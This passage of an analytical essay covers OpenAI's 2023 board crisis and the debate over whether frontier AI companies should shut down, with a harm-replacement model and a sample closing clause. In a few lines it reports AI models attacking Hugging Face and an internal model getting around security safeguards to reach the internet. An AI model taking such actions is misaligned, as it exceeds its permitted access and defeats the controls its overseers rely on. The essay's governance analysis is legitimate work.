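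The next day the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Brockman learned in an eight-minute call that he had lost his board seat. He resigned soon afterward and expected to start a new AI company with Altman, according to Lopatto (2026).

By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a company that could hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he did not want the two men to start a competitor or recruiters to hire away OpenAI's staff. Microsoft was also prepared to buy the OpenAI shares of employees who joined. One co-founder put the cost at about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*,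 while Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion.

The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic that same weekend. According to Sutskever, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but he did not know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call with the board. They were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. Toner testified that she had thought the merger "an option worth considering" among difficult ones, as Field and Lopatto reported.

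A merger would have put OpenAI's work under a rival that presented itself as more careful, which is close to what the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter provided for. But Sutskever did not mention the Charter in his account of the call, and the directors were trying to end a crisis they had already started.

On Sunday the board issued a statement defending the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission". It also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati had refused to sign the statement and was by then helping Altman try to return. The two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked at about 2:30 a.m. whether things looked good or bad, she replied, "Directionally very bad." He asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". She told him that the directors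 "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him from controlling AGI.

Employees then sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever had signed by Monday morning. Within days, more than 750 employees had signed, nearly the whole staff. Sutskever later testified that he changed sides to try to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

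Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. In court, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included the removal of the old board and Nadella's approval of the new one. Nadella denied having demanded that the board reinstate Altman.

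### Toner's remark about destroying the company

At a meeting during the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered "something to the effect of that it is consistent", and that he thought she had put it even more directly. In their letter, the employees quoted the board as saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", which became the best-known line of the crisis.

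Toner gave her account to the Wall Street Journal that December, which Robison (2023) summarized in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*. She said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the dismissal might cause the company to collapse, and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign immediately. She considered this an attempt to intimidate her. She maintained that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission", because the nonprofit's purpose of ensuring AGI benefits humanity came first.

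This general principle is hard to fault. A nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, and Katya Fels Smyth drew the same distinction between mission and organization when she closed Full Frame. Even Sutskever, who opposed letting OpenAI collapse, said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which the answer would be yes, though he thought it was "definitely" no in November 2023.

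He was probably right about that. If OpenAI had collapsed that week, much of its staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, a company not controlled by a nonprofit. The remark also didn't help the board with the employees listening, who had just heard a director say that losing their employer might be acceptable, while the board would not explain in any detail what Altman had done.

### What the directors were trying to do

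Toner told the Journal that the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". After leaving the board, she wrote that the decision was about the directors' ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". At the trial, she attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

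She had an obvious reason to present the decision this way, but the board's actions support her account. It appointed an interim chief executive in the document that dismissed Altman, and three days later it found another. Murati, whose complaints had helped start the process, testified that her concerns were "completely management related". OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

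Safety was still part of the background, since some of the untruths the directors suspected were about safety reviews. The board's vague announcement also left outsiders to guess at its motives. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Toner had ties to that movement, and many of its members worry about AI. Khosla's explanation makes the dismissal sound like an attempt to stop AI development, and it spread long before any of the directors testified.

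### The limits of legal control

The board used its legal powers to reverse its own decision to fire Altman because it could not control the people and resources the company depended on. No court overruled it, and nobody found a flaw in its vote. In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played at the trial, Altman acknowledged that the board had the legal power to fire him but said that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. He said in court that the old board had, technically, rehired him and appointed its successors.

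The employees could leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Those who expected to sell their OpenAI shares also had a financial reason to want Altman back. News reports at the time described a planned sale of employees' shares to investors, led by Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put the sale in doubt. But Microsoft was willing to buy their shares, so they might not have lost much by carrying out their threat to leave.

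It is hard to tell how far money motivated the employees who signed. Some probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, because the board had not explained itself, or because everyone around them was signing. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares that weekend.

OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's computers. Nadella testified that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams to OpenAI, according to GeekWire. During the crisis he said publicly that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", referring to the computing underneath OpenAI's models and the products built on and around them. He testified that he had only wanted to reassure customers. Zilis found the remark "terrifying" because she thought it described complete control.

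The independent directors held no shares and had careers elsewhere, so their private stake, P in the earlier illustration, was small. People in that position should find it easiest to put a purpose ahead of an organization. But the illustration assumes that whoever votes on a decision can carry it out, and at OpenAI hundreds of people with larger stakes could make the decision unworkable.

The employees' threat to resign worked because the board wanted OpenAI to keep going. If the directors had meant to close the company, they would not have needed the staff, so losing them would have given the board less reason to back down. But the work would still have resumed at Microsoft.

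### Whether better preparation would have helped

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman. Courthouse News reported that Nadella, who could not get clear reasons from the directors, called the affair "amateur city". Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust, and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

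Toner put some of the blame on Murati. She testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would continue as interim chief executive, but would not tell her team that her complaints had contributed to it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". This may not be fair to either woman's motives, but it does show that the directors made a practical mistake by removing a popular leader before making sure that his replacement would defend the decision in public.

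A better prepared board could have interviewed the executives itself, chosen a successor who would defend it, and published specific examples of what Altman had done. It could also have sounded out Microsoft and waited until the share sale was over. Most of these steps would have made Altman more likely to hear about the plan, and Sutskever thought the plan would fail if he did.

A better-prepared board might have kept Murati and Sutskever on its side, and that might have been enough to hold the staff. But any board, however careful, might have lost given the money at stake and Microsoft's offer. One week's events are not enough to determine how much the result was due to the directors' poor preparation rather than their weak position, because both pushed toward it.

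## Whether the lessons carry over to AI companies

In June 2026, MichaelDickens proposed that one frontier AI company should close and announce that powerful AI "could end the human race" and that it did not know how to make the technology safe. One reply, easier to answer than the others, was that OpenAI's board had already tried this and failed. But the board wanted the company to carry on without Sam Altman, not to close.

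### The essay and its critics

Dickens argues mainly that shutting down would make an AI company's warnings more credible. AI companies have warned of disaster for years while building the thing they warn about, so governments have some excuse for not taking the warnings seriously. A company that gave up hundreds of billions of dollars by closing would be harder to ignore. It might also reassure rivals who say they would slow down if others did. Dickens doubts that one closure would be enough to bring about regulation or a joint slowdown, but he thinks it has a better chance than racing ahead while doing a little safety research.

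Warnings alone seem to have little effect, at least on investors. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Investors still valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it went public the next month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

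Several of Dickens's readers doubted that closing would have much more effect. People might say the company was making excuses because it could not win the race. One reader imagined a rival's chief executive telling investors the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut down, and that his own company had a new technique for building it safely. Another worried that if Anthropic closed during its public quarrel with the White House, it would look like it was just giving up.

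*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) treats closing mainly as a question of timing. It lays out a plan for Magma, an imaginary developer that cares only about preventing catastrophes and starts within a few months of the frontier. Until AI speeds up software research about threefold, Magma should build more capable models as fast as it can, because the models are probably not very dangerous yet and the company gains money and influence. After that, it should join a coordinated pause if one is possible. If not, its choice depends mostly on its place in the race. If it is among the leaders, it should continue, since it can still give up later. If it is about to fall decisively behind, it should "self-destruct", which means letting others overtake it and spending far more on safety while it still has some influence. Clymer holds these last two rules only weakly.

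Clymer thinks closing would make a trailing company's warnings more credible, because officials might otherwise suspect it of trying to slow down the leader. But one of his readers guessed there was only about a 15 percent chance that the main actors would listen even if OpenAI, then in the lead, closed after its AI did something extremely dangerous. The reader expected them to ignore a company that was not in the lead. If that is right, closing would be least persuasive from trailing companies, which would lose the least by it.

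Closing would also end the company's safety research. Dickens replies that this research does little to reduce the risk of AI taking over, and that much useful work does not need the newest models. He considers the fear of lawsuits from investors a poor reason to risk everyone's lives, and believes Anthropic could legally close. Stockholders might not vote for it, however. Readers also looked for a precedent, such as a tobacco company that closed once everyone knew smoking was harmful, and found none. The closest example they found was Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, which stayed in business after its owners gave nearly all its shares to a nonprofit in 2022.

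### Leaving instead of closing

In an open letter, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, even if the companies themselves won't act (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He rejects both the argument that America must get there before China and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to get there first.

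Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

An employee can leave without a board vote. But the people who leave are the ones who care most about the risk, so those who remain may be less willing to stop when it matters. In the earlier illustration's terms, the average w inside the company falls. Like the Norwegian judges, those who leave can resign in protest only once.

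In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, organized a public statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. *The MisAnthropic Statement* asks readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" but neither asks it to close nor says what it should do instead. This omission probably helped attract signers who agree on little else, including Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants AI development stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for it to go faster.

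### Why the companies say they should stay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the fullest defense of continuing to build AI. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them. Amodei also asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He believes AI can be built safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

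When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it worried that careless rivals would set the pace. It also wrote that a responsible developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

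Amodei concedes that being in front speeds up the whole field, and that his strategy still works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz (2026) builds on both concessions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's lead encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's own standards are far too low. The concessions weaken the case for staying in first place, but they don't show that Anthropic should close.

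Amodei's views have also changed. Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei still held that slowing down was impossible. By September he wanted companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build its successors. He doesn't say how many times faster, but the period in which Clymer's imaginary company could race freely may be over.

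### The replacement calculation

An example with invented numbers makes the disagreement about rivals easier to follow. Let H be the harm a company's work will do if it stays open, and let r be the share of that harm that rivals would cause in its place if it closed. Let S be the harm its safety work prevents, and let G be the harm prevented because the signal sent by closing makes governments or other companies more careful.

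If the company stays open, the total harm is H − S. If it closes, the total is rH − G. Closing is better when the second total is smaller, which means

(1 − r)H + G > S.

Suppose H = 10, S = 2 and G = 0. Closing then helps only if r is below 0.8, so rivals must take over less than four-fifths of the harm. If the signal is worth even 1, the limit rises to 0.9. Other assumptions move it further:

| Assumption (H = 10) | S | G | Closing helps if r is below |
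|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Modest signal | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Safety work achieves little | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Safety work achieves a lot | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Closing makes others more reckless | 2 | −1 | 0.7 |

Dickens would probably choose something like the third row, and Amodei the fourth. Anthropic's argument about the least careful developers setting the pace implies that r could even be above 1. If rivals did the same work more dangerously, so that r = 1.1, closing would help only if G were above 3.

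Nobody knows any of these four numbers. H depends on systems that do not exist yet. S is hard to estimate because the company's published methods would remain available after it closed, and some of its researchers would continue their work elsewhere. G is a guess, since no company of this kind has closed on principle.

Researchers might learn most about r, because they could watch where a closed company's customers and staff went, though even that could mislead them. Rivals might take over every customer within a week using models they already had, but if the main danger comes from the next generation of models, r would depend much more on whether the researchers and computing power moved to a rival. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft together, which suggests a high r. But if the leading company speeds up the others, as Amodei accepts, its departure would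 slow them and r would be lower.

The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits. If H means harm minus benefits, H is negative for a company that expects its models to do more good than harm. Closing would then make things worse unless rivals replaced the work or the signal was strong. Much of the argument between Dickens and Amodei is therefore about H, though both also write a lot about rivals.

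### What a charter could supply

Some of the features that helped other organizations close would be fairly easy to write into an AI company's charter. One of the hardest to write is the trigger, the condition under which the company must close. Dickens asks anyone who would close a company in some circumstances, but not yet, what those circumstances are and how people would recognize them. Amodei's promise to stop if he changes his mind does not answer these questions, because it depends on his own beliefs.

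An incident is easier to check than a forecast. METR, for example, investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Amodei has since given outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, so someone other than management could report such an incident there. But a severe penalty can discourage honest reporting. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how, under the old policy, reaching a higher capability level would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had done so. A rule that could close the company would give it a much stronger reason.

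The decision should therefore lie with people who would lose little if the company closed. Anthropic's trustees are in that position, and since April 2026 Anthropic has let them request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. They could plausibly judge whether a trigger had been met. The founders, who control the stockholder vote, could sign a binding agreement to vote for dissolution if the trustees called for it, though they have shown no sign of wanting to.

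In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. His objection applies to private trustees too, since the public does not choose them.

A closing foundation can give its money to another charity, but an AI company's most dangerous assets are its model weights. The company could delete them, but then nobody could study them and creditors might sue. It could instead give them to a custodian. Such a custodian is at least conceivable, since Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has no shareholders and has more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. The custodian would need very good security. Clymer expects the most capable state hackers to target weights, and a company that is losing staff would be easier to hack than a fully staffed one.

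An AI company that dissolved itself would have little control over who used its computing power next. Suppliers own much of it and would rent it to someone else, quite possibly a rival.

The government might also seize a closing company's assets. One of Dickens's readers expected the US government to demand the company's weights, chips and research for national security reasons, then pass them to its own program or a well-connected competitor. Another reader put the odds of this at about even and doubted that the government could build as good a laboratory. No charter can prevent a lawful seizure. Deleting the weights before announcing the closure might keep the government from getting them, but the directors would have to hide the plan from their own stockholders.

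Staff shares are another obstacle, as OpenAI's board learned. Anthropic could promise to compensate employees if it closed, as Atlantic did with severance, but the sums would be much larger. If employees held a tenth of the company, paying them in full at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would cost $150 billion, more than the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand before its share offering. Partial compensation might be enough for people who joined for the mission. A new company could avoid much of the problem by paying its staff in cash from the start, though it would struggle to recruit against rivals that offer shares.

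Duties to users are easier to provide for. A business that has built its software on one company's model needs time to switch to another, and the closing company has to protect or delete its customers' data. A charter could require a reserve to pay for several months of service.

A charter provision offers little protection if the charter is easy to amend. Besides the founders' controlling share, Anthropic has created a class of shares for employees that carries no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters. If employees and founders together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz believes, the people with the most to lose from a closing rule could help remove it. A better arrangement would require any change to the rule to have the consent of an outsider who gains nothing by giving it. The state attorneys general have a role somewhat like this at OpenAI.

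One reader of Dickens's essay suggested that companies should secure the option of shutting down before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic has now sold its shares, and its new stockholders did not buy them expecting a rule preserving that option. Its founders could probably still add one if the board agreed.

### A sample clause and how it could fail

Here is an invented example, in plain words, of a closing rule for a company structured like Anthropic. A legal version would need to be much longer.

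1. The trustees choose three outside evaluators and pay them from a fund that the company cannot take back. The evaluators have the same access as employees.
2. If two of the three find that one of the company's models has attacked outsiders without instructions and that the company failed to stop it, they publish the finding. The company stops training more capable models that day.
3. The company then has twelve months to satisfy the evaluators that it can prevent another such attack. If it fails, the board must propose dissolution and the founders must vote for it.
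4. Before dissolving, the company serves its existing models for six months, pays its creditors and staff, and gives its weights to a custodian that may study them but not sell them or train them further.
5. Nobody may change this clause without a year's public notice and the consent of both the trustees and the state attorney general.

The evaluators might never publish a finding. They would depend on the company's logs and on employees willing to talk to them, and managers could avoid running the tests most likely to reveal problems. Even honest evaluators would hesitate if two signatures could end a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The clause therefore begins with a halt, which is easier to order and reverse than dissolution, though everyone would know that dissolution might follow.

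The company could also get out of the clause, as Anthropic got out of its promise to pause in less than two and a half years. Founders who no longer wanted to close could refuse to vote as they had promised, and a court might take years to force them. They could instead ask the attorney general to consent to an amendment, arguing that a Chinese competitor was only months behind. The attorney general, as an elected official, might well agree, particularly if the federal government wanted the company to keep going.

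Finally, the clause might work as written and still close the wrong company. The Hugging Face attack would probably have triggered the clause at OpenAI, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that gives evaluators full access will find more of its own accidents than one that does not. If only the more careful company had such a clause, it could close because of a fault that its rivals shared and never reported. If H = 10 and S = 2 as before, with no signal and r = 0.9, closing would prevent harm worth 1 and lose safety work worth 2.

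A law that applied to every company would avoid much of that problem, because fewer rivals would be free to take over the work. Amodei's proposals for legislation include evaluators inside each company and limits on the speed of AI development, but none of them would close a company.

### Steps short of closing

Companies have already taken much smaller steps. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. In November, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It also adopted an experimental rule that when a new model advances the frontier, the company must wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, stressed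 that no incident had prompted the training delay. These steps show that a leading company can voluntarily give up some time, but a few weeks is a very small sacrifice compared with stopping.

Several of Dickens's readers preferred that a company stop training new models and keep serving its existing ones. This would need no stockholder vote, the company would keep its income and safety team, and customers would lose nothing at first. Suppose a halt sacrificed only 0.5 of the safety work's value and sent a signal worth 0.5. By the earlier formula, it would help whenever r was below 1. A halt is also reversible, which makes it easier for a board to accept but less convincing to rivals.

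Amodei's writing offers some support for a halt. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so a company could do years of useful research without training anything more capable. But its income would fall as customers gradually left for newer models, and it would still owe its computing suppliers. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz reports, but it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

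One reader suggested a partial halt, in which Anthropic would stop pre-training (the first and broadest stage of building a model) and only refine its existing models. The reader also warned that some refining methods seem to encourage worrying behavior, so more refining could backfire.

Dickens's alternative is for a company to spend its whole budget on safety research and on getting developers to coordinate, until the money runs out. A reader of Clymer's essay thought this was the right way to self-destruct, because it would greatly increase the world's spending on safety. This option resembles a foundation's spend-down and would make the best use of the company's money. It would also be the hardest for stockholders to accept, because they would lose their investment over several years. Directors of a public benefit corporation could defend some of this spending as balancing profit against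 purpose, but probably not a plan to spend everything. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed to try it with its own wealth, since it has no owners, though most of that wealth is in OpenAI shares.

Merging into another project, as in OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, would leave one fewer competitor. Clymer lists joining a leading developer among Magma's options, mainly to gain access to more powerful systems. But the merging company's researchers and computing power would keep working at the frontier, so r could be close to 1, and the combined company would have more power than either had before. Competition authorities might also object. A merger therefore makes sense only if the other project is clearly more careful, and the two companies are poor judges of that. Bengio observes that each of the American companies claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally.
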